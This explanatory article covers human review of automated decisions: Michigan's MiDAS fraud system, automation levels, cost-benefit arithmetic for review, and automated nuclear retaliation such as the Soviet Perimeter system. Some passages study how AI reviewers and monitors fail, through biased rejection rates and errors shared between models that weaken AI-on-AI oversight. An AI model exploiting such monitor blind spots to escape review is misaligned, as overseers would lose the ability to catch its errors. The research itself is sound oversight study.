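# Human review and override of automated decisions, and the risks of acting without deliberation

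## Automated decisions and the places a person can hold in them

An automated decision system is software that selects an action about a person, an object or an event, and may also carry it out. Such systems stop welfare payments, turn down loan applications and screen job candidates, and many act without anyone considering the particular case. Governments and companies often respond to errors by adding a person to the process. That person may examine the machine's decision before or after it takes effect (review), and may have the power to replace, block or cancel it (override). Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that more than forty government policies require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions. How much protection the added person gives depends a good deal on when they act, what they can see, and what happens if they do nothing.

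The simplest decision software follows fixed rules, such as opening a fraud case if the wages a claimant declared differ from the wages the employer reported. Anyone can read such a rule and trace a bad result back to it. Other systems use machine learning to work out from past cases how to weigh a person's characteristics, and then give each new case a score. Police in Durham, England, used such a tool to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Even the designers of the more complex learned models sometimes cannot explain how a score came about. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both kinds of system as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

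AI agents complicate human review because they carry out many steps from one request. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and acts in an environment. In their running example, a user asks an agent about the economic effects of generative AI, and the agent may search the web, choose sources, download data, run code and write a document. The user's consent to the request is weak evidence that they would have consented to each later step.

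### One letter, four arrangements

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to send many letters demanding repayment of benefits. The system ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes the process, drawing on lawyers and court documents. The software searched employers' and claimants' records and flagged possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to an electronic mailbox that the recipient might have had no reason to check, allowed ten days for an answer, and sent a letter charging fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, it began taking money from wages and tax refunds.

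The same letter could reach the same person in other ways. The software might only give advice, showing a caseworker a note that two wage figures differ and that repayment looks due. The caseworker then reads the file, perhaps telephones the employer, and either writes the letter or closes the case. Or the software might work out the sum and draft the letter, but send nothing until the caseworker presses a button to approve it. A point where the system cannot act until someone agrees is called an approval gate.

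A veto arrangement reverses that default. The letter goes out on Friday unless a caseworker pulls it from the queue first. With later review, the letter goes out at once, the deductions follow, and a person opens the file only if the claimant appeals or an auditor happens to pick the case.

If the caseworker is off sick for a week, the letter still goes out under a veto or later review, but not under advice or consent. Michigan's process relied on the claimant to interrupt it, and she had ten days to answer questions she might not know about.

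Engineers and lawyers describe these positions in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if each action needs their consent, as in both the advice arrangement and the approval gate. A person is on the loop if they can stop actions that would otherwise proceed. A person is out of the loop if they have no part once the system is running. This includes the official who hears the appeal, who had no part in sending the letter even if they can later cancel the debt.

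Sources use these terms differently. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in" the loop, including people who hold a veto. This holds even if the person does the job badly, because the laws they study often require a human without ensuring that the human can do the job. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025), distinguishes approving outputs, monitoring with the power to intervene, and examining a decision after the affected person objects. It also notes that a monitor may check every output or only a sample, a difference the loop image hides. Statutes define these roles in their own ways, which affects who owes legal duties to whom.

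### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale of automation comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people on the surface control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how much of that work a computer could take over. The table lists their ten levels in the condensed form that later became standard, with the repayment letter as the example.

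| Level | What the computer does | The repayment letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A caseworker compares the records and writes the letter |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows: close the case, ask for payslips, demand repayment, allege fraud |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows two of these |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends demanding repayment |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The letter goes when the caseworker presses the button |
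| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter goes on Friday unless the caseworker withdraws it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The letter goes, and the caseworker receives a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The letter goes, and the caseworker can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its program calls for it | The letter goes, and the caseworker hears of it only if it meets a preset test |
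| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The letter goes, and no caseworker has any part in it |

Levels 2 to 4 cover advice, level 5 is the approval gate and level 6 is the veto. Levels 7 and above differ only in what the person is told afterwards. They don't reflect whether anyone can get the money back, so an agency with a quick, free appeal and an agency with none could be at the same level. This is less of a fault than it seems, because the 1978 report never set out to guide designers, though critics complained that the list didn't do so. In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explained that the levels were meant to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not.

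A single ladder of automation also combines functions that a designer can separate. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split automation into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. In a modern lift, the passenger chooses the floor and the lift goes there automatically. The Michigan cases included a similar mixture. According to the agency's press release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the computer alone decided more than 20,000 cases, while in roughly 28,000 others it identified the suspected fraud and staff had some involvement afterwards. In that larger group, the analysis was automatic and staff made the choice, at least in part.

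The function a person holds affects which mistakes they can find. Northern Express reported on a Michigan claimant whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. The agency asked for weekly figures, so she halved each payment. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, the numbers did not match, and MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. A caseworker whose only task was to approve the letter would have seen a real discrepancy. To find out that it had been misinterpreted, the caseworker would have had to do some gathering and analysis by hand, by checking the payslips or asking the claimant. The claimant cleared her name after a year and a half and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

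A human choice can depend on a lot of automatic work. The EDPS warns that a person who accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it has, in effect, left the decision to the machine. Some writers call this "quasi-automation". Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and researchers have studied it in many experiments.

For AI agents, Feng and colleagues rebuilt the scale around the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its tasks at any time. A consultant gives preferences and corrections while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it reaches a step marked as needing permission, and an observer can only watch. The approver is thus in the loop for the marked steps and out of it, or at best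 on it, for the rest, so the approver's control depends heavily on who marks the steps. Companies have begun to sort their agents this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls as the agent's autonomy rises.

Feng and colleagues also argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while one that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised in the background all day. If they are right, and the examples seem hard to dispute, better software does not by itself determine what role the person should have.

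### What deliberation contributes

Deliberation here means that a person considers a particular case before the action takes effect, with time, information and the power to decide otherwise. A caseworker who approves 300 letters in a morning is a human in the loop, but is hardly deliberating. An appeal may involve careful thought, but it comes after a letter alleging fraud has been sent.

The most obvious contribution a person can make is noticing error. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of the fraud findings MiDAS made on its own were wrong, compared with 44% where there was a human reviewer. The reviewers may not explain this gap, because the two figures come from different sets of cases. Nobody assigned the cases at random, so the easier or more clear-cut ones may have gone to staff. An error rate of 44% is also terrible, since it means the agency wrongly accused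 people in nearly half of the cases that had a person somewhere in the process.

A person can also bring in facts that the system lacks, as a telephone call would have done for the claimant who was paid fortnightly. In a medical example from Crootof and colleagues, software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. That is reasonable for most patients, but it makes the estimate wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, but a physician who knows the patient can correct for it.

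A person can also refuse to carry out a decision. If the debt is genuine and the rule permits the letter, but the claimant is in hospital, a caseworker may decide not to send it, or not this month. Refusing takes authority as well as judgment. In Poland between 2014 and 2019, employment advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it, according to the EDPS. Advisers under those managers may have recognised that a classification was wrong but been unable to act on it.

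A person who has considered a case can give reasons for the outcome, which help the recipient decide whether to accept or contest it. Reasons also seem to affect legitimacy, though the evidence is thin. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, but it mattered far more whether the data had been collected for that decision or aggregated by a third party. A person can also construct an explanation afterwards to fit the machine's output, and that kind of explanation doesn't help anyone contest the decision.

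Organisations also keep people in these processes to slow a system down, protect jobs, show respect to the person affected, or have somebody to blame. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which purpose they intend, since a name and signature are enough for an employee whose job is to absorb liability, but one who must correct errors needs the power to change the result.

### Why people take it out

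There is a serious case for removing deliberation, partly because it saves time. Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to review, and others pile up faster than staff can clear them. Government Technology reported that MiDAS worked through cases dating back to 2007, and a September 2014 review of the agency found that tasks from such legacy cases took up a third of the agency's workload.

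Cost is closely related. If each file took half an hour (an assumed figure), one person would have needed between five and six years to work through the 20,000 cases that MiDAS decided alone. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes the $52 million system as designed to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review from claims. The state also hoped to reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). These are ordinary aims for a public agency, since money spent checking routine claims cannot be spent on anything else.

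Consistency may be the best argument for automating decisions. Two caseworkers can decide the same file differently, and one caseworker can decide it differently on different days. A program treats like cases alike. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping Michigan's unemployed, thought MiDAS was catching far too many innocent people, but he told Michigan Public (2015) that computers are more efficient, more consistent and cheaper than human adjudicators. Crootof and colleagues add that tailoring decisions too much to individual circumstances would lose the fairness that consistency brings. However, a program applies a bad rule just as consistently. A rule that misreads fortnightly pay will misread it for every claimant who halves a pay cheque, whereas several caseworkers would probably not all make the same mistake.

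Designers have also hoped that automation would keep out prejudice and pressure. An official may dislike the applicant's accent, owe the applicant's cousin a favour, or worry about what the boss wants. The EDPS describes experiments that lend support to the last concern. The European Commission's research centre studied 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow the recommendations of a fair system than those of an unfair one, and who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Software can absorb the same prejudices from its designers and its data. But pleading does not change a program's decision, which is useful for some purposes. A threat that nobody can call back may be more believable than one that depends on a person's nerve, so people sometimes automate a response to give up their own freedom to relent, a step known as commitment.

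## When a pause before acting is worth its cost

Reviewing automated decisions takes time and money on every case, but it helps only when the automated decision was wrong and the reviewer notices. An agency that has a caseworker check each repayment letter before sending it therefore spends a little on every letter to prevent occasional serious errors, and it can estimate whether the check is worthwhile.

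In the simplest case, the reviewer never makes a mistake, and review is worthwhile whenever the probability of an error is greater than the cost of a review divided by the harm the error would do. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this rule, the standard cost-loss model, to a system that must either release an answer or send it to a person. If an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, the system should send it to the person when a review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but release it when a review costs 40%.

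Real reviewers miss some errors and stop some correct decisions. The fuller calculation needs six quantities. The values shown here are invented, for an agency far more accurate than Michigan's was.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the machine's decision is wrong | 1% |
| H | Harm from a wrong decision that takes effect | $10,000 |
| d | Catch rate: the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer stops | 60% |
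| f | False override rate: the share of right decisions that the reviewer stops | 2% |
| B | Cost of blocking a right decision | $200 |
| c | Cost of one review | $15 |

The chance that a letter is wrong and the reviewer catches it is p × d, and each catch saves H. The expected saving is 0.01 × 0.6 × $10,000, or $60 a letter. Against this, the reviewer sometimes blocks a letter that was right, which costs 0.99 × 0.02 × $200, or $3.96 on average. The review itself costs $15. So review pays when

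p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × B + c

and here it does, with $60 on the left and $18.96 on the right. If the reviewer catches only 10% of the errors, the saving falls to $10 and the agency loses about $9 on every letter it reviews. The break-even catch rate is about 19%.

The inequality compares review only with letting the machine act alone, but an agency can also send no letters. That would be a bad idea with the values above, because blocking the correct decisions would cost an average of $198 a letter. However, if the error rate were 93%, as it was for MiDAS's unaided fraud findings, and everything else stayed the same, sending nothing would cost $14 a letter. That is less than a review costs, so an agency with such an inaccurate system should turn it off before considering whether to hire reviewers.

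*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers when a person should check the fields that software reads from financial documents. It combines the reviewer's misses and false overrides into one number, the probability that a field is still wrong after review. If that probability is 5% and a review costs 20% of the loss from an error, a person should check only the fields that the software is less than 75% likely to have read correctly. The threshold changes with the stakes, so a company that reviews every field below "90% confidence" is probably checking too many trivial fields and too few important ones.

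Choosing which cases to review matters most when the machine is better than the person. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital tool called DocBot that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while doctors working alone get 80% right. If the doctors' judgment replaced DocBot's in every case, accuracy would fall. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) states that handing over a set of cases raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the machine on that set. The hospital could raise accuracy by sending doctors only the cases where DocBot is right less than 80% of the time, if it could identify those cases and the doctors stayed 80% accurate on them.

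The six quantities also affect one another, since a longer review usually catches more errors. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts under instructions that counted each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 4.5%. The reviewer almost always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that threshold. Yet a single lookup caught a third of the planted defects, so the first minutes of checking were much more useful than the last. Modelling in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggests that the catch rate can also fall when a tiring reviewer is sent more actions.

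### What waiting is worth

H is the harm that remains after any repair, so it is larger for an irreversible action. The economic theory of irreversible choices grew out of arguments about developing wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when uncertainty about the future should count against an irreversible development. Claude Henry published a similar argument in 1974. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, presents Arrow and Fisher's problem as a choice between keeping a virgin redwood forest and opening it to clear-cut logging. Logging now removes the option of keeping the forest, while waiting leaves both choices open. If the authorities may learn more about what the forest is worth, they should be willing to pay something to wait. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open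 *option value*, or sometimes *quasi-option value*.

Suppose an action yields +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Acting now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting subtracts 1 from the payoff but reveals which outcome the action would produce, so the person acts only if it would yield +10. This gives waiting an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Waiting would be better than acting now as long as it subtracted less than 4.

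Now suppose that someone can undo the mistake, so that the total loss from it is 2 instead of 20. Acting now is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, which is better than waiting, even though the action is just as likely to be wrong as before. Giving up 1 to wait is worthwhile only if the total loss from a mistake after repair is more than 5.

This is the review inequality again, with p = 20%, c = 1, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes. Waiting is worth less when the check is less reliable. If the check caught only a quarter of the bad actions and never blocked a good one, waiting would be worth 4, the same as acting at once.

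*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a general definition of option value as the average result of choosing after learning the truth, minus the result of the best choice made beforehand. In the first example, that is 8 − 4 = 4. Option value can't be negative, because a person who learns the truth can still make the choice they would have made without it. But Fisher stresses that waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns from it. If a repayment letter sits in a queue until Friday and nobody opens the file, the delay causes some harm and brings no benefit.

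Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument also relied on information arriving whether or not anyone acted. Sometimes only action produces the information. For example, an agency may not discover that its software misreads fortnightly pay until claimants write back with their payslips. In that case, a small trial, with a refund ready for anyone it harms, may be better than a long wait.

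Most actions are only partly reversible. Sunstein suggests asking what it would cost to reverse an effect, since even a lost forest can sometimes grow back at great expense. Michigan could refund the money it had taken, but not the year and a half that one claimant spent clearing her name. An agency that labels its letters "reversible" because it can issue refunds would omit most of H from its calculation. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that the organisations running them match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. That seems right, though an agent's developer may not know how hard reversal would be for the person affected.

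Option value can also be small. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forest right. By analogy, an agency would often do better to find out how much a wrong letter harms a claimant than to refine how it values waiting.

### Noticing an error and objecting to it

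A reviewer who stops 60% of wrong letters and 60% of right ones does no better than someone rejecting letters at random. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things that a single accuracy figure combines. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. *Response bias* is how readily they object, given what they think they have seen.

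*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. It covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, so someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and misses. Two reviewers with different standards could look equally careless when each is judged by the other's.

Sensitivity is usually measured as d′ = z(d) − z(f), where d is still the catch rate and z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer who objects equally often to right and wrong letters scores zero, and the reviewer who objects to 60% of wrong letters and 2% of right ones scores 2.3. The results below use the same costs as before and keep sensitivity fixed, changing only how readily the reviewer objects.

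| Reviewer | Catch rate | False overrides | Sensitivity | Gain or loss per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original reviewer | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | +$41 |
| Equally sensitive, with the best threshold | 80% | 7% | 2.3 | +$51 |
| Equally sensitive, objecting more readily still | 88% | 12% | 2.3 | +$48 |
| Rejecting at random | 60% | 60% | 0 | −$74 |
| A weak reviewer | 10% | 2% | 0.8 | −$9 |
| Equally weak, with the best threshold | 31% | 10% | 0.8 | −$4 |

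In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the best threshold is the odds that an output is right multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. Here that is 99 × $200 ÷ $10,000, or about 2, so the caseworker should stop a letter if the evidence is at least twice as likely to come from a wrong letter as from a right one. The original reviewer was too reluctant to object, and a simple instruction could improve their results. The weak reviewer loses money at every threshold, so an instruction alone would not be enough. They would need better evidence, better training or a cheaper way to check.

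In two experiments, people's readiness to object changed while their ability to tell when an objection was warranted stayed about the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence, including those who knew more about the task. In the forensic work that inspired the task, accepting a match on less evidence would mean more false accusations. The participants were laypeople recruited online, so the result may not apply to trained investigators.

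Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in the other direction among AI reviewers. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, while the researchers varied how thorough a check was claimed in the accompanying text. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of claimed checking. But in the most affected model, more detailed claims raised the rejection rate for correct recommendations from 58% to 96%, a problem its catch rate alone would not reveal. The two strongest models barely changed. The evidence of each error was always visible, so the near-perfect catch rate doesn't show how well the models would catch hidden errors.

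### Errors the reviewer and the machine share

A reviewer can be accurate in general and still miss most of the machine's errors. Suppose the machine and the reviewer, working separately, each get 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, the reviewer will catch 90% of the machine's errors, and both will fail in only 1% of all cases. If they make exactly the same errors, the reviewer will catch none, and both will fail in 10% of cases. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) shows that the joint failure rate rises linearly between these extremes as the correlation of errors goes from 0 to 1. At a correlation of 0.3, the reviewer catches only 63% of the machine's errors, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot does not bring that rate back up.

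Humans and AI sometimes make the same errors because the case itself is hard. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives an example from breast screening, where lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI. Human experts also share errors with one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's well-known finding that teams of programmers working independently made correlated mistakes.

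*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people and AI make many of the same mistakes. The study combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When a person disagreed with the AI, a second person broke the tie. Neither had seen the AI's answer. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

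Seeing the machine's answer can make a reviewer's errors overlap further with the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found that physicians using a failing AI did better than the AI but worse than physicians working unaided. So review can pass the test in the inequality, which compares it only with the machine alone, and still leave patients worse off than if physicians had worked without the machine. A caseworker shown only MiDAS's two wage figures is missing the same information as the software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats the independence of a given person and machine as something to measure, and warns that the way an organisation arranges the review can easily destroy it.

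Using a second AI as the reviewer doesn't avoid the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. Measuring this overlap normally requires knowing the right answers, which an overseer often doesn't. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) partly addresses this by pairing each claim with its opposite. If two models both accept a claim and its opposite, they must share at least one error. Most pairs of models the researchers tested shared errors by this measure, which gives only a minimum for how much error they share.

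### Where the calculation is weak

An agency rarely knows p, but it can work out how large p would have to be for a pause to be worth its cost. With the values above, that is about 0.32%, or one wrong letter in 316. A careful audit of a few thousand random letters would show whether the true rate is anywhere near that. If the rate is changing or the machine's confidence scores are unreliable, the audit goes out of date. The OECD's chapter points out that even when nobody can put a probability on an outcome, waiting may help by revealing the probabilities.

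The person who bears H often doesn't decide whether to pay for the review. Say a wrong letter costs the claimant $10,000 but costs the agency only $500 in staff time on the appeal. Review then saves the agency $3 a letter and costs it $18.96, so a manager who watches the budget will cut it. Companies have a similar incentive with AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive for those who deploy agents and can undermine the main reason for using them, their ability to work on their own. This gap between who bears the harm and who pays for review is probably the best economic argument for making review a legal duty, but it applies only where the reviewer's catch rate is high enough to make review worthwhile.

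When a wrong action could be catastrophic, tiny differences in the estimated chance of error can determine whether a review is worthwhile. Suppose a wrong action would do $10 billion of damage. If the chance of error is one in a million, the expected harm is $10,000 per action, which justifies a $200 review. If the chance is one in a hundred million, the expected harm is only $100, and the review is not worth its cost. A few thousand safe actions would be too few to show which estimate is right. Averages also assume that gains elsewhere can make up for a loss, which is not true when an error kills a patient or, as with a false alarm of nuclear attack, might start a war. Sunstein adds that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from money, so even a very large dollar figure misdescribes them. In such cases, it seems wiser to decide which errors are unacceptable and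 design the system to avoid them than to argue over tiny differences in p.

Delay also causes losses, mainly on correct decisions, because most decisions are correct. If delaying each correct letter cost $42, the original reviewer would produce no net gain. In the earlier example, if the value of the good outcome falls from 10 to 5 during the wait, waiting is worth 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3, compared with 4 for acting at once.

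In an emergency, waiting can itself cause irreversible harm. If a doctor spends an hour confirming a stroke, the patient may lose brain tissue that no later treatment can restore. Climate policy poses the same problem over a longer period. Money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, but warming that occurs while governments gather evidence is also hard to reverse. Sunstein concludes that there are often irreversible losses on both sides, and that the choice depends on how likely and how large they are. In such cases, the irreversibility of acting isn't enough reason to wait.

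A quick action sometimes has more option value than a pause because it leaves more room to change course. A bank that suspects a transfer is fraudulent can hold the money for an hour while someone telephones the customer. If the suspicion is wrong, the customer usually loses an hour, whereas money sent while the bank investigates may be gone for good. The hold can be automatic, and the person's time is better spent deciding whether to release the money.

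## Automation as commitment: threats that cannot be called back

Being able to change one's mind is valuable when waiting may bring new information, but it can be a weakness against an opponent. If a government threatens a response that would also ruin its own country, the opponent may reasonably expect it not to follow through. The government can counter that expectation by handing the response to a machine, in which case the purpose of the automation is to remove deliberation.

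Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist, developed this argument in the 1960s. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises it and tests part of it with surveys. The paper begins with the problem that a nuclear threat is hard to believe when two countries can each destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Schelling described nuclear crises as contests of nerve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not back down.

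### A game of chicken

Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. The payoffs here are invented, with a crash ten times as bad as losing.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets +1 |
| A goes straight | A gets +1, B gets −1 | A gets −10, B gets −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If neither can commit or predict the other's choice, in equilibrium each goes straight 10% of the time. Either choice then has an average payoff of −0.1, and the drivers crash in 1% of games.

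Now suppose A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out the window while B is watching. A can only go straight, so B must either swerve and get −1 or crash and get −10. B swerves, and A gets +1 by having given up the option to swerve.

If both drivers throw out their steering wheels, neither can swerve and each gets −10. If there is a chance q that B has already thrown out the wheel, and B would otherwise swerve on seeing A commit, then committing is worth 1 − 11q to A. Swerving is worth at least −q, so committing is worse than swerving once q passes 10%.

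The trick also fails if B doesn't find out in time. If B still goes straight 10% of the time, A's expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, the same as before. If B is sure that A will swerve, B goes straight and they crash. The Soviet Union makes this mistake in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. It builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but an American general sends in the bombers before the Soviets have announced it.

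Many commitments don't threaten anyone. People give their car keys to a friend before drinking, or put savings in an account that charges for early withdrawal, because they expect to be tempted later. Governments let an independent central bank set interest rates partly so that they cannot cut rates just before an election. These commitments can also go wrong, for instance if a saver needs the money for a medical emergency, but they don't depend on frightening an opponent, so there is less reason to rule out exceptions for emergencies.

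### Why an override weakens the threat

Suppose A keeps a spare steering wheel under the seat. It could prevent a crash if B has fainted or hasn't noticed that A's first wheel is gone. But if B knows about the spare, B may go straight and count on A to use it. If A would use it with probability r, going straight is worth r − 10(1 − r) to B, and B will swerve only if r is below about 82%. A spare wheel that A is 90% likely to use would make the car much safer, but B would no longer swerve in response to the threat.

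If the loss from a crash is 100 instead of 10, B will still swerve even when A is 97% likely to use the spare wheel. The threat of a nuclear war may therefore work even if someone would probably stop it. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and gave the example of two mountaineers tied together. A mountaineer who threatens to jump is not very believable, but one who moves closer to the edge makes an accident more likely, and the other may give in to avoid it.

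A government could keep an override and still frighten its opponent. However, the threat then works only because the override might fail, and it might also fail when the alarm is false. The ideal override would block a launch only when the alarm is false. An officer who checks whether an attack is real, and would certainly retaliate if it were, does not weaken the threat. But an opponent has no good way to distinguish that officer from one who would refuse to kill millions of people under any circumstances. Both can refuse to launch, which makes the system safer but the threat less believable.

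### The Soviet dead hand

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders first. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and from a Soviet exercise in November 1984:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it lets the station act on its own.
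2. Equipment at the station detects nuclear explosions nearby and registers any break in communication with the general staff.
3. If it finds both, it forms a launch order complete with unlock codes, and transmits the order through a buried antenna to rocket sites as far as 600 miles away.
4. Special communications rockets launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
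5. The nuclear missiles fire without any action by their local crews.

In the 1984 exercise, the communications rocket took off from a test site at Kapustin Yar and relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart that looked like an ordinary test.

Sources differ on whether anyone could have stopped Perimeter after the general staff switched it on. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz say that the system transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Gizmodo also says that the system left the final step to a person, and adds that it waited between 15 minutes and an hour if the line to the leadership was still open. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls Perimeter "partially automatic"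 in an article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who perfected the system before it went on duty in 1985.

If Blair is right, the team was present but had no part in the decision to launch. In the other accounts, Perimeter needed a person's approval, and that person would have just lost contact with every superior while instruments detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. They might have refused, but refusing at that moment would have been extremely hard.

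The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years, so as a threat it had the same flaw as the machine in the film. In a Wired article that the blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes, Yarynich and another source, Zheleznyakov, said the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who may lose the ability to retaliate has to decide within minutes of a warning. If retaliation is guaranteed, the leader can wait and see whether any missiles land. This explanation fits the secrecy better than deterrence does, though Yarynich was describing a system he had helped build. It also means that automating a last resort could, at least in principle, give people more time to deliberate beforehand.

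### Proposals for an American version

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that American leaders were running out of time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six. A president could be dead or cut off before giving an order, and an opponent who expected that might be tempted to strike first.

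Lowther and McGiffin saw three options that didn't involve AI. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack and retaliate later, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or station weapons close to its opponents so that they too would have little warning and might agree to negotiate. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack and order a response from a list the president had approved in advance. This goes further than Perimeter, because the software would determine what kind of attack was coming and choose the response. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that AI has failed many times and that it can't learn nuclear war through repeated play, as a program can learn Go. They also said their main concern was not which option the country chose.

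In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the threat was neither as new nor as fast as claimed. Hypersonic gliders are slower than ordinary missiles over long distances, Russia's nuclear torpedo cannot reach a command post in Nebraska, and submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with the information available in a war. It would lack the full view that a Go program always has of the board, because an enemy will feed false data to some sensors and destroy others.

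The point about speed is still disputed. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, agrees that gliders are not substantially faster than older missiles, but warns that they can manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before being detected, which could leave only a few minutes to decide. O'Brien's other argument holds even if Singer is right. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea, and their commanders could carry written orders to open if the government were destroyed. If those submarines can retaliate days later, nobody has to decide in six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin objected that relying on surviving forces means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But automatic retaliation would not save most of those people either, unless it deterred the attack.

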